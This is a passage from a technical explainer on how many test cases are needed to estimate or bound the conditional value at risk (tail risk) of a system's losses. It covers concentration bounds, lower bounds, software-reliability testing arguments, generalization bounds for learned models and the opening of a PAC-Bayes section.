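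With n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, nα is 1,000. Setting δ = 0.025 keeps the total failure probability at 5%. The empirical value then falls at most 0.089 below the true CVaR if the true CVaR is 0.5, and at most 0.014 below it if the true CVaR is 0.02. Brown's error term is 0.143 in both cases.

The true CVaR appears on both sides of this inequality, so a tester cannot just add the right-hand side to the estimate. But the inequality rules out every value of C that is too large for the observed sample, and the largest remaining value is a valid upper bound. With the same numbers, an empirical CVaR of zero gives an upper bound of about 0.012. Mhammedi and colleagues also rearrange the inequality so that only the empirical value appears on the right.

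### Why the estimate is too low on average

The empirical CVaR is biased downward because it minimises the sample version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula over all thresholds. At the true VaR, the sample formula's expected value is the true CVaR. The minimum is never above the sample value at that threshold and is often below it.

The size of the bias depends on nα. If a system's loss is 1 in exactly 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, its true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1. A sample of 1,000 cases contains 10 failures on average. If it contains 7, the empirical CVaR is 0.7, but if it contains 13, the empirical CVaR is 1, because the three extra failures fall outside the worst 1%. Samples with too many failures therefore can't offset those with too few, and the estimate averages about 0.88. With 100,000 cases it averages 0.987. More generally, *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities*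 (2020) describes the estimator as biased but consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sample grows.

A tester who splits 100,000 cases into 100 batches, computes CVaR in each and averages the results will get about 0.88 for this system, while computing it once on the pooled cases gives about 0.987. For a mean loss, the two procedures agree exactly. The inequalities above need no separate correction for the bias, because they bound the gap between the estimate and the true CVaR, which already includes it.

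### Sampling from a substitute

Pariente and Indelman extend the DKW method to systems that are hard to sample but have a substitute that is easier to sample. Suppose the substitute's distribution function exceeds the target's by at most a known gap g at every loss level. Estimating the substitute's distribution function from a sample adds an error of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), so the upper bound is the same formula as before with ε replaced by g + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

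The test used a mixture of five bell curves, cut off at −1 and 1, and substituted a single bell curve with the same mean and variance. At α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, computing bounds from the substitute was about 3.2 times as fast as estimating CVaR from the mixture. The bounds are intended for agents such as robots, which must evaluate many possible actions quickly when planning. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies them to agents that only partly observe their surroundings.

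Using the bound still requires knowing the gap between the two distributions. Pariente and Indelman estimated it in their experiment by simulating both, which requires sampling the one that is harder to sample, and an estimated gap does not give the guarantee that a proven one would. Drawing more cases from the substitute does not reduce the gap. With α = 0.01 and a gap of 0.005, the bound treats half of the tail as having the maximum loss, so the upper bound is at least 0.5 however many cases the tester draws.

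## What is the smallest number of samples that could suffice?

The bounds for a fixed system all need a number of test cases that grows at least as fast as 1/α. A better method might need fewer, so theorists also prove lower bounds, which apply to every method. A minimax lower bound is an error that no method can beat on every distribution in a stated class, here all distributions of losses between 0 and 1. The usual proof describes two systems whose risks differ but whose test results look almost the same. If n results cannot distinguish the two systems, no calculation on those results can give the right risk for both.

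### Clean tests

Failure probabilities are the easiest case. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 when p = 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore report 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability.

If all n tests pass, a valid 95% upper bound on the failure probability can't be much lower than 3/n. Suppose a rule set the bound at 2/n. A system with a failure probability of 2.5/n would pass all n tests about 8% of the time, and the bound would be false each time. This exceeds the allowed error rate of 5%.

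To certify a failure probability of one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 4.7 million tests. The system has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is exactly one in a million, it gets through 3 million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it can fail at most about once in 28 million cases.

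The number of clean tests needed is approximately ln(1/δ)/p, so the confidence parameter δ and the failure probability p have very different effects on the cost:

| Failure probability to rule out | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of tests needed by less than five, whereas making the failure a thousand times rarer multiplies it by a thousand. For CVaR, the sample size similarly scales as 1/α with the tail level α but only as ln(1/δ) with the confidence parameter δ. So a tester can be extremely confident of a statement about the worst 1% of cases and still know almost nothing about the worst millionth.

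### The argument from software reliability

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. Regulators required the failure probability of some aircraft equipment to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and manufacturers were beginning to build such equipment around software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify a probability that low. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies of the system at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years. Certifying the figure at 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone takes three times as long.

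Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions, and a straight line fitted the logarithms well. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because that bug would so rarely cause a failure. Across six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

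The other idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. That figure depends on independence, and establishing independence takes as much testing as before. If each version fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence would put joint failures at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure at all. Knight and Leveson also tested independence directly by having 27 versions of one program written and running them on a million inputs, and far more errors coincided than independence predicts.

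Butler and Finelli found an exception. Their requirement was a failure rate per hour, but testing time depends on the number of inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a day needs about 1.3 years. They thought the shorter figure was optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer over each input and someone must also check whether each answer is right.

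Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, after considering tests, bug-fixing records, redundant designs and evidence of good engineering practice. Combining these supported stronger claims than any one of them could, but the claims often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what was required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini held that the basic message was still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the simulator, and about the program that decides whether each result is correct, limit what a tester can claim. They also denied having set a fixed limit, although others often credited them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed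 a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that of a later proposed reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), the engineers Daniels and Tudor agreed that statistics cannot establish the required levels of reliability, and objected to using them for software much more generally. They pointed to nearly 30 years of service experience with software built to DO-178, the aviation industry's guidance on development practice. Littlewood and Strigini replied in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, though a loosely stated one. A good record after massive use is also not the same as high confidence before a system enters service.

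Their reply gives a case where testing worked. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B only had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, because other protections backed it up, including a hard-wired secondary system. Testers eventually demonstrated that figure with high confidence. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

Daniels and Tudor had also attacked the assumptions that demands are independent and that the failure probability stays constant. Littlewood and Strigini found both plausible for a reactor, where a year may pass between demands, and noted that more general models exist for other systems. This dispute matters less for a lower bound, because a method that must also work for systems that violate these assumptions needs at least as many tests to guarantee success.

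A more constructive reply uses evidence other than tests. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software contains no faults, rather than for any particular failure rate above zero. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed an experiment to check a theory that turns confidence that software is fault-free into a conservative prediction of failure-free operation.

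Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a program has no faults, and it then passes n tests. If it does have faults, the probability that it passes the n tests and then fails in the next n uses is at most 1/4, whatever its failure rate, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed a test already. The probability of any failure in the next n uses is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.25/0.9, or about 3%. Without the reviewer's prior confidence, the tests only bound the failure rate at 3/n, and a program with that rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next n uses.

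The improvement depends entirely on the 90%, which does not come from the n tests. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the data needed to justify such a figure, for example on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) recommended writing out the probabilistic argument anyway, since people can then see whether a claim is outlandish and what evidence a more modest claim would need.

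### Two systems that n tests cannot tell apart

For CVaR the cost is higher still. With pass-or-fail losses, CVaR is p/α as long as the failure probability p is at most α, so an error in p grows by a factor of 1/α. Let one system fail with probability α/2 and another with probability

α/2 + c√(α/n)

where c is a small constant. Their CVaRs are 1/2 and 1/2 + c/√(αn).

The number of failures is the only relevant information in n tests. The first system averages nα/2 failures, with a standard deviation of about √(nα/2). The second averages c√(nα) more. This difference is about 1.4c standard deviations however large n is, so the likely counts for the two systems overlap heavily.

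The formal version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an average test result favours one distribution over another. For two small failure probabilities, it is at most about the squared difference divided by the larger probability. Here that is no more than (c²α/n)/(α/2) = 2c²/n per test, or 2c² for all n tests together. The n cancels because the second system's failure probability gets closer to the first's as n grows. With c = 1/4, the two error probabilities of any rule for deciding which system produced the data add up to at least about 0.75, compared with 1 for guessing without data.

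An estimator that came within half the gap for both systems would give such a rule, because one could pick the system whose CVaR was nearer to the estimate. So every estimator must err by at least about 1/(8√(αn)) on one of the systems, with probability more than a third. Turning an estimator into a rule for telling two distributions apart is Le Cam's method, and Mansouri uses it to prove that the 1/√(αn) rate is unavoidable. A tester therefore needs on the order of 1/(αε²) samples to reach accuracy ε.

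For α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 samples, compared with 100 for a mean loss at the same accuracy. Comparing two specific systems gives a firmer number. Failure probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0007 correspond to CVaRs of 0.5 and 0.7, so any method that always comes within 0.1 with 95% confidence must be able to tell the two systems apart. In 10,000 samples they average 5 and 7 failures, with standard deviations of more than 2, so no method could reliably distinguish them. Keeping both error probabilities to 5% takes about 160,000 samples. The smallest explicit bound for a fixed system required 1.24 million, so better mathematics could reduce that number by a factor of at most about eight.

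If the sample is so small that nα is about 1, even a crude estimate of CVaR is impossible. With α = 0.001, a system that fails with probability 0.0005 has a CVaR of 0.5, and one that fails with probability 0.001 has a CVaR of 1. In 1,000 tests, the first has no failures 61% of the time and the second has none 37% of the time.

A system with almost no tail loss needs fewer tests. Showing that its CVaR is at most ε requires ruling out a failure probability above αε, which takes about 1/(αε) times ln(1/δ) tests without a failure. For α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, αε is 0.0001, so this takes about 30,000 tests at 95% confidence. The advantage over the general case grows as the required accuracy becomes finer. At ε = 0.01, the failure-free case takes about 300,000 tests, while separating CVaRs of 0.5 and 0.52 takes about 14 million.

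Between these cases, the number of tests needed depends on the true CVaR. If it is C, the count of failures varies enough that about C/(αε²) tests are needed, which equals 1/(αε) when C is as small as ε. The error term in the inequality of Mhammedi and colleagues shrinks with the true CVaR in the same way. A safer system therefore needs fewer tests to reach a given accuracy ε, but the number still grows in proportion to 1/α as the tail becomes rarer.

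### Ordinary learning hidden inside the tail

The two-point argument concerns measuring one system, but a developer may instead use the data to choose a model. The many ordinary cases may provide little information about the size of the tail, and Mansouri shows that in the worst case they do not help with choosing a model at all.

The proof converts an ordinary learning problem into a CVaR problem. Suppose the ordinary problem is to learn an image classifier with a low mean loss. The proof constructs a new distribution that produces a real image with probability α and otherwise a blank one, on which every classifier has zero loss. Since losses are never negative, the real images make up the worst fraction α of cases for every classifier, so each classifier's CVaR on the new distribution equals its mean loss on real images.

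This also follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. At η = 0, the expression to minimize is the expected loss over all cases divided by α, which equals the mean loss on real images. For a positive η, it is the mean over real images of the larger of the loss and η, which cannot be lower, and a negative η does not lower it either. CVaR therefore equals the mean loss on real images for every classifier, so finding the classifier with the lowest CVaR is the same task as finding the one with the lowest mean loss on those images.

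At α = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 cases from the new source contains about 100 real images and 9,900 blanks. If a method could learn well by the CVaR standard from those 10,000 cases, a developer with only a few hundred real images could add the blanks, run the method, and learn an ordinary classifier better than known lower bounds allow. The number of real images varies by chance, so Mansouri lets the developer start with four times the expected number, here 400. The probability of needing more is exponentially small in nα.

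Lower bounds for ordinary learning carry over to CVaR, up to constant factors, with nα in place of n. For example, choosing among M models has an unavoidable worst-case excess risk of order √(ln M/n) for mean loss and √(ln M/(nα)) for CVaR. Mansouri proves that requiring differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the output, adds an unavoidable error proportional to 1/(nα).

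### Training with convex losses

A similar limit applies to training algorithms that adjust a model's parameters a little after each example. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied convex losses, for which every local minimum is also a global one. Let G be the largest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, and let R be the radius of the region that the algorithm searches. Each step of the algorithm draws one random case and reveals its loss and gradient at the current parameters. Levy and colleagues prove that for some fixed constant c, an algorithm limited to

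T ≤ c(GR)²/(αε²)

steps will, for some distribution and some convex loss, end with an expected excess CVaR above ε. The result holds for any ε below GR/64. For the mean loss, the corresponding number of steps is of order 1/ε².

The bound holds even for a model with one parameter, so the difficulty does not come from having many. It also holds if each step reveals the loss at every parameter value for that step's random case. The proof again uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart, both close to a pass-or-fail variable with failure probability α. The loss is the parameter multiplied by the observed value. The best parameter value differs between the two distributions, so a learner that cannot tell them apart will choose badly for at least one.

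Levy and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches this limit apart from logarithmic factors. Previously, ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with the threshold as an extra parameter, was guaranteed to succeed with on the order of 1/(α²ε²) samples. At α = 0.01, the new guarantee is smaller by a factor of about 100, ignoring the logarithms. No algorithm can remove the remaining factor of 1/α for all convex problems.

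The known lower bound for sequential processes does not establish the 1/α dependence. Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat (2023) prove in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* that estimating the CVaR of a long-run discounted cost takes at least order 1/ε² samples.

All of these limits concern the hardest distributions in a class, so a tester who can justify a narrower class may need less data. For example, Levy and colleagues analyze the downward bias of the empirical CVaR. This bias can be of order 1/√(αn), and it reaches that size for pass-or-fail losses. If the quantiles of the loss rise at a limited rate toward the worst cases, the bias is at most of order 1/n for every α.

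That condition is strong for safety purposes. If the rate is at most 1 and α = 0.001, the worst possible loss is at most 0.001 above VaR, which leaves hardly any tail to estimate. The condition therefore excludes a system that almost always has zero loss and very rarely has a loss of 1.

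## Do the bounds still hold after a model is chosen to fit the data?

The bounds for a fixed system assume that the tester chose the system before drawing any cases. Training breaks this assumption because the developer compares many models on the sample and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose each of 1,000 candidate models fails on 0.5% of cases, independently of the others. With pass-or-fail losses and α = 0.01, every candidate has a CVaR of 0.5. A developer tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. Any one candidate has a 0.7% chance of passing every case, but at least one of the 1,000 does so in 99.9% of samples. The developer keeps that one, which has an empirical CVaR of 0. If the model had been fixed in advance, passing all 1,000 cases would give a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.3 on its CVaR. The selected model's true CVaR is still 0.5, so the bound is almost always wrong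 for it.

The fixed-system bounds apply again if the selected model is tested on fresh cases. But the fresh sample must contain enough tail cases of its own, so it has to be large when α is small. The test also comes after training, so it can't establish beforehand whether minimizing the empirical CVaR is likely to find a good model. Establishing that requires uniform convergence, a guarantee that the empirical and true CVaR are close for every model in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one the developer picks.

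### Finite classes and the union bound

For a finite class of M models, the union bound is enough to cover whichever model is chosen. If the bound for each model fails with probability at most δ/M, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ, even if the failures are related. Accounting for the choice of model therefore means replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) in the bound.

In the example, a clean run of 1,000 tests then shows only that CVaR is at most 0.99, which is nearly useless. To bring the limit back down to 0.3, the developer needs about 3,300 cases, or about 5,600 with a million candidates. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so even a large search is practical.

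Mansouri applies the union bound to the concentration inequality for a fixed model and obtains a uniform error bound of order √(ln(2M)/(αn)) over M models. This matches the lower bound for choosing among M models, so the dependence on α cannot be improved for finite classes.

Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, had stated a weaker result, with an error of

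(1/α) · √(ln(2M/δ)/n)

A tighter one-sided bound follows from the same proof. The proof applies the union bound to Brown's two inequalities, and only the inequality for overestimates has 1/α outside the square root. By the other inequality, the true CVaR of each of the M models exceeds its empirical CVaR by at most √(5 ln(6M/δ)/(αn)). With 1,000 models, n = 100,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.24, while the stated two-sided bound is 1.03 and therefore vacuous.

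### Infinite classes

A model with adjustable weights belongs to an infinite class, so ln M is infinite. But with n cases, we can tell models apart only by their losses on those cases, and many different weights give the same or nearly the same losses.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d applies this fact to pass-or-fail losses. It is the largest number of cases on which the models can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures. Straight lines that separate points in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split some sets of three points in every way but no set of four. On n cases, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns, so d ln(en/d) replaces ln M. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, this is about 102, compared with about 7 for a thousand models.

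For losses that vary in degree, the corresponding quantity is the pseudo-dimension. Each case gets its own cut-off, and a model's loss on that case is either above or below it. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of cases for which, with some choice of cut-offs, the models in the class produce every possible pattern of above and below. Curi and colleagues use a covering argument to get a bound in terms of the pseudo-dimension. They replace the class with a finite set of models such that every model's losses are within 1/√n of those of some model in the set. Changing every loss by at most 1/√n changes CVaR by at most 1/√n, so a union bound over the finite set is enough.

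Even at the better rate, the bound is informative only if nα is well above d. At α = 0.01, that means more than 100 training cases per unit of dimension. Large neural networks usually have a dimension far above the number of training cases, so these bounds are vacuous for them.

Rademacher complexity depends on the data as well as the class. Give each of the n cases a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the model whose losses match the signs best. The complexity R is the average of that best match over the random signs:

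R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(h, zᵢ) ]

Here ℓ(h, zᵢ) is the loss of model h on case zᵢ. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) describes R as measuring how well the losses can correlate with random signs. The signs split the sample into two random groups, and R is large if some model does much better on one group than on the other. When R is large, a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on new cases. A single model has R = 0, and a class that can produce any pattern of passes and failures has R = 1/2. For mean losses, the uniform error is at most about 2R plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n).

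### Adding the threshold to the model

These tools apply to averages, and an empirical CVaR is not an average of separate terms. The standard proof gets around this with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. It treats the threshold η as one more parameter of the model and gives each pair of model and threshold a "lifted" loss:

η + (ℓ(h, z) − η)₊ / α

For a given pair, the lifted loss is an ordinary loss on each case z. Since the original losses lie between 0 and 1, so does the best threshold, and the proof only has to cover thresholds in that range. A uniform bound for averages then gives a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average of the lifted loss is within ε of its expected value for every pair at once.

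Now take any model h, including one chosen from the data, and let η̂ be the threshold that minimizes its sample average. Then

true CVaR of h ≤ expected lifted loss at (h, η̂) ≤ sample average at (h, η̂) + ε = empirical CVaR of h + ε

The first inequality holds because the true CVaR is a minimum over all thresholds, including η̂. η̂ can come from the same sample because ε covers all thresholds. The same argument with the true threshold in place of η̂ shows that the empirical CVaR exceeds the true one by at most ε.

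*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses this proof for models whose predictions feed into a decision. It considers regret, which is how much worse a decision is for being based on a prediction. Regret is hard to train on, so the method minimizes the CVaR of a substitute loss that is never below regret. The CVaR of the substitute is therefore never below the CVaR of regret, and an upper bound on the first also holds for the second.

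### Excess risk

Write ĥ for the model with the lowest empirical CVaR and h* for the one with the lowest true CVaR. The excess risk of ĥ is the sum of three differences:

- the true CVaR of ĥ minus its empirical CVaR, which is at most ε;
- the empirical CVaR of ĥ minus that of h*, which is at most zero because ĥ has the lowest;
- the empirical CVaR of h* minus its true CVaR, which is at most ε.

The total is at most 2ε. This can be improved because h* does not depend on the sample, so its difference needs only a fixed-system bound. For the class of 1,000 models with n = 100,000, α = 0.01 and a total δ of 0.05, Brown's inequality with the union bound gives 0.242 for ĥ, and Bernstein's inequality at the true threshold gives 0.087 for h*. So with 95% probability, the chosen model's CVaR is at most 0.33 above the best in the class.

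### A general bound for optimized certainty equivalents

Lee and colleagues carried out the lifted proof for a whole family of risks, the optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs). An OCE has the form

min over η of { η + E[φ(L − η)] }

where φ is a convex function that never decreases, with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. (At a corner, 1 must lie between the slopes on either side.) The choice of φ determines how heavily the risk penalizes losses above the threshold. The bound depends on φ only through its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope it reaches. For losses between 0 and 1 the constants are:

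| Risk | φ(t) | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 1 |
| Mean plus c times the variance (c ≤ 1/2) | t + ct² | 1 + 2c |
| Entropic risk, ln(E[exp(γL)])/γ | (exp(γt) − 1)/γ | exp(γ) |
| CVaR | max(t, 0)/α | 1/α |

With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical and true CVaR of every model in the class then differ by at most

(1/α) · ( 2E[R] + (2 + √ln(2/δ))/√n )

and the excess risk is at most twice this. For the other risks, the steepest slope replaces 1/α. The entropic risk with γ = 4.6 has about the same factor as CVaR at α = 0.01. The same bound holds for risks that average the smallest losses instead of the largest, which some training methods for mislabelled data minimize implicitly.

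The threshold adds at most 1/√n to the complexity, however rich the class. Lee and colleagues also point out that earlier CVaR bounds relied on fixed measures such as the VC dimension, whereas R can be much smaller than those measures would imply when the data are easy.

However, the factor 1/α makes the error in Lee and colleagues' bound large. With n = 100,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the error is 1.24 even for a class of one model, where R = 0. Brown's inequality gives 0.143 for the same model. Lee and colleagues' bound would require 15 million cases to bring the error below 0.1.

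### Where the extra factor comes from

An error of order 1/(α√n) is much larger than one of order 1/√(αn). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, they are 0.32 and 0.03, before any complexity terms. A bound with the larger error needs 1/α times as many cases to reach the same accuracy, or 100 times as many in this example.

The difference comes from one step of the proof, where Lee and colleagues use the contraction principle to bound the complexity of the lifted losses in terms of that of the original ones. Under this principle, applying a function with steepest slope s to the losses multiplies their complexity by at most s. For CVaR, s is 1/α, but the function has that slope only for losses above the threshold and is flat below it. When α = 0.01, about 99% of cases are below the right threshold.

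The contraction step loses precision because it allows for every case in the sample, as if each could affect the tail average. In a sample of 100,000, about 1,000 cases are in the tail. The sum of 1,000 random signs typically has a size of about √1,000 ≈ 32, and CVaR divides this by nα = 1,000, which gives 0.03. The contraction bound uses all 100,000 signs, whose sum typically has a size of about √100,000 ≈ 316, and dividing by the same 1,000 gives 0.32. The same loss of precision occurs when Hoeffding's inequality replaces Bernstein's for a fixed system.

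For classes of finite pseudo-dimension d, ordinary learning theory already has a remedy. A relative form of uniform convergence gives smaller errors to functions with smaller averages. If a function with values between 0 and 1 has a sample average of a, its expected value exceeds a by at most order √(a · d ln n/n), plus a smaller term. At the threshold that minimizes the empirical formula, the average excess loss is at most α. Putting a = α and dividing by α gives an error of order

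√(d ln n/(αn))

The smaller dependence on α extends to these classes, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, this term is 0.34, compared with 3.4 when 1/α is outside the square root.

Most recent bounds for learned models do not use this refinement. *Gen-DFL* (2025), which studies generative models for decision-making, gives an error bound of order (1/α)√(d/n), where d is the combined dimension of inputs and outcomes. It attributes the 1/α to the scaling of the lifted loss, and claims that this scaling adds a factor of 1/α to any standard concentration bound. That is true of bounds based on the range, but not of Bernstein's inequality. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* uses the complexity of the excess losses directly. However, its thresholds go as low as zero, and most cases can exceed a threshold that low, so the rarity of tail cases does not necessarily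 make that complexity small.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) uses Bernstein's inequality, but its bound still contains the factor 1/α. It bounds the expected gap between a model's empirical CVaR on the training sample and on a second sample, using the information that the learned model carries about each training case. To limit the variance, it assumes that every case could have the largest possible influence, 1/(αn). If a total information of I is spread evenly over the cases, the leading term is √(2I/n)/α. The paper notes that a faster rate would need further control of the variance. Mulumudi and colleagues also have 1/α in their bound, but they prove that it is unavoidable in their setting, where losses have no upper limit and only a moment is known.

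Some model classes are simple only if one ignores loss differences smaller than some γ. For mean losses, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) proves that the error can be reduced to γ plus a sampling error that shrinks at the same rate as for pass-or-fail losses. Earlier results had either a multiple of γ or extra logarithmic factors. A CVaR proof that applied this result to the excess losses would also have to divide γ by α, so with both at 0.01 this term would be 1, too large for the bound to be useful.

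Mhammedi and colleagues avoid the contraction step by bounding the CVaR of a distribution over models. The complexity term in their bound shrinks as the empirical CVaR decreases.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Uniform convergence bounds must hold for every model in a class, including many that no algorithm would choose. A guarantee for one training algorithm can avoid this requirement. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (Soma and Yoshida, 2020) analyzes stochastic gradient descent on the lifted loss. The algorithm adjusts the model and the threshold together after each case, uses each case once, and returns the average of the model parameters it has visited.

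The proof requires every case to be new. The current model and threshold then do not depend on the arriving case, so its lifted loss is an unbiased estimate of their expected lifted loss, which is at least the current model's CVaR. The expected excess CVaR of the averaged model is therefore at most the algorithm's expected regret per case, which is the extra lifted loss it incurs compared with the best fixed model and threshold. The averaging step requires convex losses.

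Let D be the diameter of the region searched and G, as before, the largest rate at which the loss changes with the parameters. Known regret bounds then give an expected excess CVaR of at most

G_α · √((D² + 1)/n), where G_α = √(G² + (1 − α)²)/α or 1, whichever is larger

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so the result can hold for models with more parameters than training cases. But G_α is roughly proportional to 1/α. With G = D = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.63 for 100,000 cases and falls to 0.1 at about 4 million. Soma and Yoshida treat α as a constant and do not examine this dependence.

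The cause is similar to the one in the contraction step. A case above the threshold can move the parameters by up to G/α times the step size, while a case below it leaves them unchanged. When the threshold is correct, only a fraction α of cases exceed it, so the average squared gradient is at most about G²/α. The proof uses the maximum squared gradient, which is of order G²/α², because the algorithm's threshold may be much too low for a while, and most cases may then exceed it.

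Levy and colleagues' algorithm for convex losses avoids this extra factor of 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. It draws a batch of cases and averages the gradients over the worst fraction α of them. The weights in that average add up to 1, so its size never exceeds G. A small batch underestimates CVaR, but using a large one at every step takes a lot of computation. The algorithm therefore uses mostly small batches and occasionally a large one, weighted so that the average result is what large batches would give.

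Developers usually go through their data several times, and after the first pass the cases are no longer new. For smooth convex losses, Soma and Yoshida extend their guarantee to repeated passes by rounding off the corner in the lifted loss. This makes the bound at most 2.9 times larger, provided the number of passes is large enough for the smoothness of the loss. For smooth non-convex losses, their generalization bound shrinks only as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many cases. It limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data, but does not guarantee that the algorithm finds a model close to the best one.

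### What training on CVaR does to the mean

Some developers train on CVaR but still judge the model by its mean loss. The mean is never above CVaR, so any CVaR bound covers it, but with the factor 1/α attached. Lee and colleagues prove a separate guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean loss of the model with the lowest empirical CVaR is at most

m* + σ*/(2α) + 4E[R] + 4√(ln(3/δ)/n)

Here m* is the lowest mean loss in the class, and σ* is the standard deviation of the loss for the model that achieves it.

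The chosen model's sample mean is at most its sample CVaR, which is at most the sample CVaR of the model with the lowest true mean. This second model's sample CVaR exceeds its sample mean by at most its sample standard deviation divided by 2α. Uniform convergence for the mean then relates the two models' sample means to their true means, so the sampling errors do not depend on α. The last term is 0.026 for n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

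If some model in the class has almost no loss, σ* is close to zero and training on CVaR does little harm. But σ* has to be small compared with α. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has a mean loss of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so at α = 0.01 the second term is still 0.5. The dual form of CVaR gives a tighter bound. Its weights average 1 and never exceed 1/α, so their variance is at most 1/α − 1, and CVaR exceeds the mean by at most σ√(1/α − 1). This reduces the second term from 0.5 to about 0.1 without changing the rest of the proof.

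In some cases, comparing sample CVaRs identifies the model with the lower mean loss from less data than comparing sample means does. Lee and colleagues compare a steady model that always loses 0.5 with an erratic one that loses 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. If the erratic model loses 1 in 55% of cases, a developer who compares sample means on 100 cases picks it or sees a tie about 18% of the time. With CVaR at α = 0.2, that probability is below 10⁻¹⁷, because the erratic model would have to lose 1 in at most 10 of the 100 cases. The advantage depends on the steady model having the lower mean. If the erratic model instead loses 1 in 45% of cases, its mean is lower, but a developer who compares CVaR at α = 0.2 would still pick the steady model, and more data makes that choice more certain.

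## What do PAC-Bayes bounds add?

Uniform-convergence bounds are usually vacuous for large neural networks because they have to hold for every model in the class. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead include a penalty that depends on how far training moved the model from a starting point the developer fixed before seeing the data. The penalty can be small even for a network with millions of weights if training moved the network only a little.

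### Priors, posteriors and the KL penalty

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over models. Before seeing the sample, the developer fixes a prior ρ₀, such as random weights scattered around an initial setting. After training, the developer chooses a posterior ρ, which usually favours models that did well on the sample. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior need not follow Bayes' rule. In the classical version, the system draws a new model from ρ for each case it handles.

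The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL = average, over models h drawn from ρ, of ln(ρ(h)/ρ₀(h))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the prior is uniform over M models and the posterior puts all its probability on one, the KL divergence is ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound for M models. If both are bell curves over the weights with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A KL divergence of 500 then means a distance of about 32σ. For a network with a million weights, that is an average shift of about 0.03σ per weight.

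Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, state the standard bound for mean loss, which McAllester proved and Maurer improved. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

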